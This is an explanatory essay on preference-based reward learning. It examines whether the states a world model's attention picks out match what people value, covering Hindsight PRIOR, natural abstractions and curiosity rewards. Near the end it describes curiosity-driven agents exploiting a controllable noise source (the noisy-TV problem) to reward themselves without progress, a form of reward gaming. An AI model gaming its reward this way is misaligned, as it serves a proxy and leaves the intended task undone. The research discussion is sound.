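# Predictive salience and normative relevance in learned rewards

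## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and what makes a state important

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine on people's choices, for tasks whose goal nobody can write down exactly. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a learning algorithm builds a reward function, a rule that scores every moment of behaviour, and the machine then learns to act so that its score is high. But people don't say which moments made them prefer one clip to the other. Some methods fill that gap with a second model that learns only to predict what happens next. They assume that the moments that stand out to this model are the ones people care about. A moment's *predictive salience* is how much it stands out to the predictive model, and its *normative relevance* is how much it bears on whether the behaviour was good or bad.

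### From choices to numbers

For a robot that carries things around a house, the *state* is its situation at a given moment, including where it stands, what it holds, and who else is in the hall. An *action* is what it does next, such as rolling forward or turning. A *segment* is a short run of states and actions, which a person can watch as a clip. The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a segment or a whole delivery. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions.

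Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a
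 behavior that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

To turn choices into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for getting scores out of pairwise contests. It makes the chance that a person prefers segment A to segment B depend on the difference between their returns, R(A) and R(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

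Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Suppose the current reward function gives a return of 3 to clip A, in which the robot brings tea to the bedroom, and a return of 1 to clip B, in which it spills some on the way. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{1}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + 2.7} \approx 0.88$$

so the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 88 times in 100. Only the gap of 2 counts; returns of 103 and 101 would give the same answer. If the person does choose A, the reward function incurs a small penalty, −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the person chooses B, the penalty is about 2.13. Training adjusts the rewards until the penalties over all the comparisons add up to as little as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for plain mistakes by treating one answer in ten as random, which would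 bring the 88 percent down to 84.

The formula remains common. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses it with one extra parameter, a temperature, which sets how strongly a difference in return affects the odds. But the formula does not quite match how people choose. *SP3O* (2026) points out that most of the literature assumes that preferences follow summed reward, even though real preferences also depend on how a segment ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the crash in the first has not happened yet. Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a segment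 by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, and found that this predicted people's choices better than summed reward in a simple grid-based driving task. So people probably consider what would happen after a clip ends when they judge it. This gives prediction some role in human judgement, although foreseeing a crash is different from judging by whichever states are most useful to a predictive model.

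### One label, many rewards

Even if people followed the formula exactly, a choice would say little about individual steps. Cut clip A into three steps and consider three reward functions:

| Step in clip A | Even credit | Credit for care | Credit for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses the hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot slows beside a child on the floor | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Robot sets the tea down | 1 | 0 | 3 |
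| Return | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If all three also give clip B a return of 1, they predict the person's choice equally well and receive the same penalty, even though they imply very different things about what the person liked. Working out which steps led to the person's choice is the *credit assignment problem*.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. With so little information, it is hard to tell which features matter, as well as which steps. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one. A reward function based on colour alone can match every label, but it will then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

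The policy usually learns from single steps, but the reward model is trained only on segment totals. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch. Policy learning uses the model's value for one state and one action, which training has not constrained. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards that a standard model had learned for a simulated robot arm closing a box, and found them almost flat across each segment, unlike the true reward. They attribute this to the training objective, which they say stops pushing the totals apart once the preferred segment's total is ahead. In fact the push fades gradually. When the preferred total is ahead by 2, the push is down to about 12 percent of its full strength, which leaves little pressure to single out the step that mattered.

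More data would reduce the ambiguity, and under ideal conditions would remove it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of every possible fragment of behaviour, down to single steps, determine the reward for every transition that can occur. If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, reward can still shift between steps, but only by potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. Rewards for transitions that the robot can never reach also remain undetermined. Both results assume that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The ambiguity in the table therefore comes from limited data and imperfect judges. Real projects have both, and Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons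 per task.

With that much data, something besides the label has to determine how much credit each step gets, and researchers have tried several approaches. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one and learn the weights from the same labels. Gao and colleagues take the weights from an expert demonstration, so that a step counts for more the closer it is to something the expert did. With 100 labels and a single demonstration, this raised the success rate on the box-closing task from 1.6 to 46.8 percent. Hwang and colleagues ask the judge to explain the preference in words. Taranovic and colleagues avoid dividing credit among steps by updating the policy on whole segments. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a model that predicts the next state.

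### World models and attention

Such a model, which learns to predict the next state of an environment from past states and actions, is called a *world model*. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports broader uses of the term, both for a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor and for general-purpose simulators used to plan and to reason about what might have been. Here, credit assignment needs only the state predictions, because the comparisons supply the reward. Given the last few seconds in the house and a command to turn left, the delivery robot's world model would assign a probability to each possible next state. It need not predict every pixel. For example, the world model in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) compresses an Atari screen into 32 variables with 32 possible values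 each, and predicts those.

Robine and colleagues' model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that combines past inputs by *attention*. They chose this design because it gives the model direct access to earlier states, whereas older networks compressed the past into one running summary. In the transformer described by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each input it can draw on. Each input gets a score based on how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If three past states score 2, 1 and 0, their *attention weights* are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The original transformer ran eight of these calculations in parallel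 in each layer and had six layers in its encoder, so a past state has many attention weights, and anyone who wants a single number must combine them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes something similar in video models that keep no running summary and instead use attention over past observations to track the current state. People are tempted to use the weights as a measure of importance because, in such a model, information from earlier steps reaches the prediction through attention.

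### Surprise, influence and what people mind

A state can stand out to a predictive model in more than one way. *Surprisal* measures how unexpected it was: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. *Entropy* measures how spread out the prediction was beforehand, and equals the surprisal the model should expect on average:

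$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Entropy and surprisal can differ greatly. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to the robot tipping over at the doorstep and the rest to it rolling on, the entropy is only about 0.011 bits. If the robot does tip over, the surprisal is 10 bits. World models learn largely by reducing surprisal. Robine and colleagues train their next-state predictor on a cross-entropy loss, which is the surprisal of the next state under the model's predictions, averaged over the encoder's distribution for that state.

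*Predictive influence* is how much altering or removing an earlier state changes the model's later predictions. One can measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is also in bits, and it is zero when the distributions match.

Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where it nearly always loads breakfast but occasionally loads towels, and shuts the load inside a compartment. The model gives breakfast a probability of 0.99, so loading it has a surprisal of about 0.014 bits. In the hall, a draught leaves a curtain in one of eight equally likely positions, which has a surprisal of 3 bits. The corridor then forks left to the bedroom and right to the bathroom. With breakfast in the history, the model gives a left turn a probability of 0.95. Replacing breakfast with towels lowers that to 0.05, a change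 of about 3.8 bits, while changing the curtain's position has no effect on the forecast. A method that assigns credit by surprisal would therefore pick the curtain, whereas one that assigns it by influence would pick the loading, which determined the route.

A state's influence also depends on what else the history contains. If the compartment had a glass door, every later camera image would show the breakfast, and deleting the moment of loading would barely worsen the model's predictions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a *belief state* as a summary of everything in the history that helps to predict the future. If later states supply that whole summary, deleting an earlier state removes nothing the model needs for its predictions.

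Unlike these quantities, normative relevance is defined in terms of people's values. It is how much a state or event bears on whether a behaviour is good or bad, by the standards of the people whose values the reward should capture. A rough test, similar to the one for influence, is to change the event, keep the rest of the clip the same, and see whether those people's verdict changes. Suppose the robot rolls into the bedroom each morning without knocking. The model predicts this, and its forecast for the next minute is the same with or without a knock, but the person in the bed may mind a lot. In another household nobody would care, and the same event would have no normative relevance.

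### What the assumption needs

For attention weights in a world model to steer a learned reward towards what people value, three claims have to be true:

1. Attention weights show which states the model's predictions depend on.
2. People judge behaviour by those same states.
3. What people judge behaviour by is what matters to them.

Verma and Metcalf openly rely on the claim that the same states are important to people and to the world model. They list it as a limitation of their method, since different people may find different states important. The claim that people's judgements reflect what matters is easier to overlook. A contractor who answers in four seconds may judge by the tea on the carpet and miss the robot's unannounced entry, which the same person would have minded more on reflection. A method that uses surprisal doesn't need the claim about attention, because surprisal is calculated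 directly from the model's probabilities. It still requires that people judge by the steps the model predicted badly, and that those steps matter to them.

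## The view that states important for prediction are the ones people judge by

A person who compares two clips in four seconds cannot weigh every frame. They notice a few moments, form an impression of each clip and compare the impressions. Verma and Metcalf cite research on visual attention to support the claim that people attend only to the states and actions they need for an evaluation. They argue that these states best summarise the clip, and that the best summary consists of the states most predictive of what follows. A transformer world model also draws on some past states more than others when it predicts, so its attention weights might stand in for the person's attention or, as Verma and Metcalf put it on Apple's research site, "approximate apriori selective attention over states".

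This view is plausible for many tasks. Someone who watched the delivery robot load the tea, pass a moving curtain and arrive at the bedroom would probably mention the loading and the arrival but not the curtain. People often want a result from a machine, and the result depends on the same earlier steps whether they are predicting it or judging it. Knox and colleagues' work on regret also gives the view some support, because it suggests that people judging a clip consider what might happen after it ends.

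The approach also requires no additional human labels. A project may have only a hundred labels, but it also has a record of every step the machine has taken, and a world model can learn from that record alone. When labels are that scarce, even a rough guide to importance could help, provided that the labels can override it.

The weak point of this view is its inference from research on attention. That research shows that people leave things out, but it does not follow that they keep whatever best predicts the future. A person who hates noise, for example, may remember a clip by its one loud bang. Verma and Metcalf present the inference from attention to prediction as a hypothesis, and their method depends on it.

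### How Hindsight PRIOR works

The method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds an estimate of each state's importance to ordinary preference-based reward learning. It computes this estimate after the clip ends, which is why the name includes "Hindsight".

Verma and Metcalf start from Robine and colleagues' transformer world model. They remove the parts that predict rewards and the end of an episode, because the reward function is still being learned, and keep the part that predicts the next state. An encoder compresses each state into 32 numbers. The model trains on the same recorded experience that the method draws its clips from, so it needs no extra time in the environment.

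To score a clip, the method feeds it to the world model one step at a time, each step being a state and an action. After the last step the model predicts the state that comes next, and the method reads off the attention weights behind that prediction. Within each layer it adds the weight on a step's state to the weight on its action. It then averages over the *L* layers, which gives each step *t* an importance score:

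$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(attn^{\,l}_{s_t} + attn^{\,l}_{a_t}\right)$$

Next, Hindsight PRIOR adds up the reward model's current rewards for the clip to get a predicted return, Ĝ. It then multiplies Ĝ by each step's importance to get a target for that step's reward, α<sub>t</sub>Ĝ. Earlier work on return redistribution used the same method to spread a known but late reward over the steps before it. In Hindsight PRIOR, the return is an estimate from a reward function still in training.

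Finally, an extra loss penalises the squared distance between each predicted reward and its target, and a constant λ sets how much this counts next to the usual penalty for mispredicting people's choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, and L<sub>CE</sub> is the penalty from the Bradley-Terry formula. Verma and Metcalf set λ to 1,000 for one group of test tasks and to 5 for the other, to bring the two losses to the same scale.

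In the earlier example, all three reward functions gave clip A a return of 3, so they fit the label equally well. Suppose the attention weights are 0.2 for crossing the hall, 0.5 for slowing beside the child and 0.3 for setting down the tea. The extra loss then has targets of 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 for those steps.

| Reward function | Rewards for the three steps | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Even credit | 1, 1, 1 | 0.14 |
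| Credit for care | 0, 3, 0 | 1.14 |
| Credit for delivery | 0, 0, 3 | 2.34 |
| Credit by attention | 0.6, 1.5, 0.9 | 0 |

The rewards in the last row also add up to 3, so they fit the label as well as the others do. Attention therefore determines how the credit is divided only when several divisions fit the labels equally well. If comparisons of other clips showed that people care little about the child on the floor, the ordinary penalty would lower the middle reward again.

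The argument is about states that predict the future, but the scores come from predicting only the state immediately after the clip. In the main tests, the world model received a full internal description of the simulated robot. If such a description is complete, a perfect model could predict the next state from the latest state and action alone. Verma and Metcalf checked whether their model still uses earlier states. For a jump from a platform to a rope in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they found that the model attended to the point of launch. That is a sensible moment to pick, but it is a separate question whether attention weights show what a prediction depended on.

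### What the tests found

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on nine simulated tasks. Six came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm opens a window, a door or a drawer, unlocks a door, presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The other three came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a two-legged walker walks, a cheetah runs and a four-legged robot walks. A program, rather than people, compared the clips. It computed each clip's return from a hand-coded reward and chose the clip with the higher return. It supplied between 100 and 10,000 labels, depending on the task, and the researchers ran every method with five random seeds.

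The main baseline was PEBBLE, a standard method that explores before it receives any labels and rescores its old experience whenever the reward function changes. Hindsight PRIOR is PEBBLE with the attention loss added. The other three baselines also extend PEBBLE; one, SURF, adds labels that the reward model predicts. The scores below compare each method with an agent trained directly on the hand-coded reward. They are averaged over all of training, so they reflect both how fast a method learns and how well it performs at the end.

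| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, mean of six tasks | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Control, mean of three tasks | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Walker walk | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah run | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six MetaWorld tasks, with a lead over PEBBLE that ranged from 0.03 on opening a door to 0.18 on sweeping. On the control tasks, SURF did better than Hindsight PRIOR on the walker and PEBBLE was marginally ahead on the quadruped, so Hindsight PRIOR's lead over SURF in the average score comes almost entirely from the cheetah. Hindsight PRIOR sometimes learned much faster than the baselines. On the door-opening task, it reached a 100 percent success rate after about 350,000 steps, while the baselines needed about 550,000.

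Hindsight PRIOR also beat PEBBLE on the window-opening task when 10, 20 or 40 percent of the labels were flipped. With 20 percent flipped, it even beat PEBBLE trained with none flipped. A good guess about which states are important should have this effect, because wrong labels can do less harm to a method that has to infer less from each label.

A gain over PEBBLE could have causes unrelated to importance, and Verma and Metcalf tested two of them. The first was that any rule for spreading out the return might help by keeping rewards from changing abruptly between steps. They tested this by giving every step an equal share, which did about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better on some tasks, but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. The second was that the reward model might benefit simply from learning how the environment works. To test this, they replaced the attention loss with one based on *bisimulation*,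 which treats two states as similar if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This did a little better than PEBBLE but also worse than Hindsight PRIOR.

The comparison with equal shares is the best evidence that the attention weights carry useful information, but another variant makes it less clear what that information is. This variant was meant to exaggerate the differences between the weights. It rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and applied a softmax, and performance stayed about the same. But a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make the largest weight more than about 2.7 times the smallest. In a clip of 50 steps, no step could receive more than about 5 percent of the return, against 2 percent under an equal split. Fairly flat weights were evidently enough for the full gain, so the method probably does not work by finding the one or two moments that decided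 the comparison. As a further control, shuffling the attention weights among the steps would show whether it matters which steps get the larger shares.

Verma and Metcalf also made λ so large that the reward model learned from the attention loss alone, and it learned nothing useful. They conclude that focusing reward on important states is not sufficient, and that the targets are not specific to the task. But the attention loss contains no information about which clip is better. If the attention weights add up to 1, any reward function that divides its return in proportion to them has an attention loss of zero, whatever the return's size or sign, and so does a reward of zero everywhere. The result would therefore have been the same however well or badly attention tracked importance.

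Verma and Metcalf conclude in their abstract that importance for prediction is "a strong proxy for a state's contribution to a preference decision". The larger difficulty with this conclusion is that the preference decisions came from a program that added up the reward of every step. Because the program had no selective attention, the method cannot have worked by matching the model's attention to a judge's. The results support a narrower claim, that in these nine tasks a reward function that follows the world model's attention helps an agent learn the behavior a hand-coded reward specifies. That is useful to know for tasks like opening a door, but it doesn't show whether a person watching the same arm would focus on the states that the model's attention picks out.

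Their appendix makes a weaker claim than the abstract. They expect attention to match "critical events", loosely defined as states that suffice to summarise a clip, but not a person's reward function, since a person may have arbitrary preferences about which the world model has no information. On this reading, attention identifies the turning points of a story, and people's labels have to determine whether those turning points matter.

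### An earlier version that rewarded the familiar

Two years earlier, Verma and Metcalf (2022) had defined important states differently in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, as those a machine visits often. Counting visits is hard when there are many possible states, so they substituted the attention of a small world model, which they had observed to correlate with how often states occur together. This definition favors familiar states, which is nearly the reverse of methods that give credit to whatever is hard for a model to predict, such as high-entropy tokens in language models.

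The earlier version also used attention more directly. It turned the rewards in a clip into shares with a softmax, and a loss based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence pushed those shares towards the attention weights. The loss is lowest when the two match exactly, which fixes the difference between any two rewards in a clip:

$$\hat r_i - \hat r_j = \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

With the weights from the tea example, slowing beside the child must earn about 0.92 more than crossing the hall, since ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The formula does not include the clip's return, so the gap would be the same whether people loved or hated the clip, and a state that often occurs in bad behaviour would tend to earn a high reward. Partly to guard against such errors, Verma and Metcalf added a second component, a classifier that took both clips as input and predicted the label. They used its gradients to estimate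 how much each step had contributed to the choice.

Verma and Metcalf dropped this direct use of attention in the 2024 version. They explain that a state's importance for predicting the future is not the same as its value under the reward people have in mind. Return redistribution accounts for this difference by taking the overall size of the rewards from the predicted return and only their proportions from attention. This is an improvement, but it still ties each reward's size to importance, so in a clip with a negative return the most heavily attended step gets the largest penalty.

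The 2022 tests used an eight-by-eight grid, where the task set by a simulated teacher was to go from the top left corner to the bottom right. Verma and Metcalf's method recovered a reward function of the right shape, negative everywhere and higher near the goal, from 40 comparisons. PEBBLE needed 96. When the researchers forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best route, but Verma and Metcalf's came closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.54 against PEBBLE's 0.82. Both methods failed with clips of only three or five steps.

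The researchers also described each square to the models with symbols a person would understand, such as being at the top edge or in the bottom right corner, and the method recovered the reward less well without them. There were only eight symbols, and one of them named the goal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from supplying the distinctions people make in this world, which are part of what the method was supposed to learn.

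### Starting from an outcome that counts

Hindsight PRIOR identifies the steps that help predict the next state, whatever that state is, whereas a newer method looks for those that led to an outcome someone has already marked as good or bad. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), a language model is given the record of an episode and names the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight for each event. A simple procedure then moves the outcome's reward back to those events in proportion to their weights. If the tea's arrival earns a reward of 3, and the model gives loading the tea a weight of 0.6 and turning left at the fork a weight of 0.3, the two events receive 2 and 1. The procedure can then repeat, moving the left turn's reward to the events that explain it, without changing the total.

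The method was tested in Crafter, a survival game in which players must gather materials long before they can use them. The whole reward came at the end of the game. In games of up to 1,000 steps, the method earned about twice as much reward as LaRe, which also uses a language model to assign credit. In games of 150 steps, the two earned similar amounts. Knowing how events lead to one another helps a lot when a reward arrives late.

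That supports using the dynamics to assign credit, with one qualification. Corcoll and colleagues stress that their explanations do not depend on the reward function. The same events explain an outcome whatever it is worth, so one set of explanations can serve many different rewards. But the method needs a reward to identify which outcomes to explain, and preference-based learning has only a verdict on a whole clip. A model of the dynamics could show that the delivery robot woke the person in the bed by entering without knocking, but only if someone had first picked out the waking as the outcome to explain.

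### Do different minds track the same things?

A broader argument for the view comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, and does not rely on attention weights. John Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) proposed to test a hypothesis with three parts. The first is that only a little of the information in a physical system helps to predict anything far away from it. The second is that summaries of this information are the concepts people ordinarily use, and the third is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts.

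The standard example is a gas in a box. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, explains that every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Detailed knowledge of their motion very soon becomes useless, and only the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help to predict anything. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, because it is a fact about gases. If trees, doors and people are like this too, a world model that predicts well will have concepts for them, much as people do.

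In the discussion below the 2021 post, Wentworth says natural abstractions are "likely to be relevant to whatever any particular agent cares about", because they are information that bears on many things in many places. A full cup of hot tea, for example, affects the carpet, the robot's next errand and the person waiting in bed. Keeping track of it is useful for prediction, and almost anyone with a stake in the household has reason to do so too. This is probably the best general reason to expect overlap between what is useful for prediction and what people value.

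The evidence for the hypothesis is uneven. In an early simulation, Wentworth built a large random network of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between 3 and 10 dimensions were enough to capture the information one region held about the other. A summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* pointed out that this result supports the first part of the hypothesis but provides little evidence about the second, because people have no concepts for pieces of a random network.

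*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has since made the theory more exact. It considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain it by different *latent variables*, which a model infers but never observes directly. For the first agent to be sure that the second agent's variables determine one of its own, that variable must meet two conditions. Mediation requires the variable to account for everything that separate parts of the world have in common, and redundancy requires that each part alone be enough to work out the variable's value.

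Suppose the robot can tell whether anyone is at home from the kitchen alone or from the hall alone, and that once it knows, the kitchen gives it no further information about the hall. Another agent's model may use quite different variables, but if those variables account for the connection between the two rooms, they must carry the information about whether anyone is at home. This is because they carry everything the rooms share, and that information is present in both. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a variable is guaranteed to be carried by the other agent's variables only if it can be read off from each room alone, since the other agent could use the state of either room as its latent variable. The results hold approximately when the conditions do, which matters because few real concepts meet them exactly.

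This is a strong result about shared concepts, but it gives little support for assigning credit step by step. Redundancy even makes such credit harder to assign, because when a fact shows in every part of a clip, as with the breakfast behind a glass door, no single moment has much influence on the prediction. The theorem also concerns whether one model's variable can be computed from another's, and neither model has to give that variable much weight.

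### Having a concept and giving it weight

A world model can represent something without representing how much it matters. The delivery robot's model may closely track whether the person in the bedroom is asleep, since sleeping people don't move, without representing that waking them is worse than bumping into a chair. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, gives reason to expect the model to have the concept of sleep. Hindsight PRIOR also needs the model to reflect how much sleep matters, because it uses the model to decide how much each step should count.

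In replies to readers of the 2021 post, Wentworth accepts that values influence which concepts a mind uses. An alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, because "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data." On this view, values do not influence which concepts are available to choose from. That is enough for Wentworth's purpose of finding a precise way to specify human concepts, but for credit assignment a learner needs to know which of the available concepts people choose.

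One reader of that post made a related point about compression. A summary that has to leave something out will depend on what its user cares about, whereas a lossless one can be the same for everyone. World models leave out a great deal. If an encoder is trained to predict joint positions, its training objective doesn't require any of its 32 numbers to represent whether a movement looked threatening.

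Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a more basic problem. People value things in the world as they understand it, such as trees, cars and other people, and they want those things to actually be well, not just to appear so. But they can judge only by their estimates of how those things are. In the essay's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. One has a genocide in a remote country. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to point out, the person may see nothing wrong and rank that world as high as the others. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably from news reports, the AI may learn that people object to the news coverage.

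The same thing could happen with clips of a robot, and importance weights would not fix it, because they divide up a judgment that the person made without the missing fact. The essay does give prediction a role in the solution. It argues that the concept of a tree corresponds to something real because studying one tree helps to predict others, and an alien could discover the same pattern. Predictive power is therefore evidence that a human concept refers to something outside the person's head, but not of how much the person cares about it. Wentworth adds that people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and no record of those choices could reveal that they do.

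By 2025 Wentworth was calling natural latents the first mathematical piece of a future theory and looking for the next one. Wentworth's plan is to understand the concepts inside an AI well enough to find a good target among them, then direct the AI's search for solutions at that target. One reader objected that "love", "humour" and perhaps "consciousness" depend on how human minds work, and may come much less naturally to an AI. Another argued that an AI built like a human mind would be more likely to have the concepts of human value, but that its designers would find it no easier to single them out, which they must be able to do for a good outcome.

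The hypothesis is largely untested on such concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents repeatedly discusses gases, dogs, trees and teacups, but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes examining a wider range of cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. In the comments, one reader suggested adding honesty and asked whether an ant trap is dishonest. Another replied that "honesty" already includes a judgement that the behaviour is good, which would explain why a wartime ambush seems hard to classify even though it is plainly deceptive. If so, a model could correctly predict every move in the ambush without being able to determine whether it was dishonest.

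Training on human language would help with this. A reader of the 2021 post noted that a system that must predict picture captions has to learn to represent the pictures in terms of the words people use. For the same reason, a language model will have learned a good deal about honesty. But the world models in Hindsight PRIOR learned from the positions and movements of simulated robots, which don't record what people call honest or rude. Such judgements can reach the reward only through labels, and the attention loss has its greatest effect when there are few labels.

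## The view that importance depends on the goal, not on prediction

On the view that importance depends on the goal, a state matters only relative to a reward, and a model of what happens next does not contain a reward. Suppose the household stops minding spilled tea and starts minding noise. The corridor still forks and cups still tip when carried fast, so the robot's model predicts both as well as before, but different moments now make a delivery good or bad.

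In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) apply this view to what a robot's camera sees. They sort visual content along three independent axes: whether a model can predict it, whether the agent can control it, and whether it affects the reward. A passing cloud, for example, is outside the agent's control. In a game of catch, the ball affects the reward but the texture of the wall does not.

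### Transitions and rewards are separate

Researchers usually describe a task like the robot's as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Changing r does not require changing P.

Now take any importance score f(s) that someone has computed from the transitions alone, pick a cut-off c that some states reach and others do not, and define a reward as follows:

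$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(s) \ge c \\ 100 & \text{if } f(s) < c \end{cases}$$

This is a valid reward for the same world. Since P is the same, f is the same too, and it now gives its highest scores to the states that are worth nothing. The construction works against surprisal, entropy, predictive influence, attention weights and any other score that does not take the reward as an input.

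The argument has limits, because a state with no reward of its own can still matter as a means. If every route to the bedroom crosses the hall, crossing the hall matters to anyone who wants something delivered to the bedroom, and a model of the dynamics can find such bottlenecks. The same may be true of irreversible steps. In practice, the scores also reflect more than the transition rule, because Hindsight PRIOR's world model learns from the agent's own record, and the agent spends more and more time in states that its current reward favours. Some information about the goal therefore gets into the attention weights, but only information that the reward model already contained.

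A defender of the prediction-based view can also reply that the argument would count against every rule for filling in what the labels leave open, because every such rule fails for some reward. Dividing credit equally among the steps, for example, fails badly when one step deserves all of it. A learner with a hundred labels has to use some rule, so the prediction-based rule should be judged by whether it works for human rewards. That seems right, and it makes the dispute empirical. A more accurate model of the dynamics therefore can't justify the rule without evidence about what people want.

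### Paying for surprise and paying for predictability

Two lines of research have used prediction directly as a reward, and they disagree about its sign. Methods based on *curiosity* pay an agent for reaching states that its model failed to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as surprisal. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse with a method called VIPER, which pays for whatever a video model found likely:

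$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = -\log p(\text{next state}) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{VIPER}} = \log p(\text{next frame})$$

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate them. With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 percent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated during play. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so an agent that seeks surprise tries to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. These results support the defender's reply, since surprise was often a usable guide to goals that people had designed, although in *Atlantis*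 and *Ice Hockey* the curious agent could do worse than random play.

A well-known weakness of curiosity is that an agent able to cause randomness can reward itself without getting anywhere. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in a 3D maze with a television that the agent controlled. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the *noisy-TV problem* by separating *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data removes. Static on a screen is aleatoric, so its surprisal stays high however long the agent watches.

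In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), one of the agent's actions filled about half of its next view with random numbers. An agent rewarded for prediction error then visited far fewer states than it did without the noise, while an agent whose reward accounted for the estimated noise was almost unaffected. A different fix failed in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which tested an older rule that rewards the drop in error after each round of learning. The resulting world model ended with a mean error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 when the agent moved at random.

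The damage to task performance can be modest. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. But the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the goal-conditioned agent.

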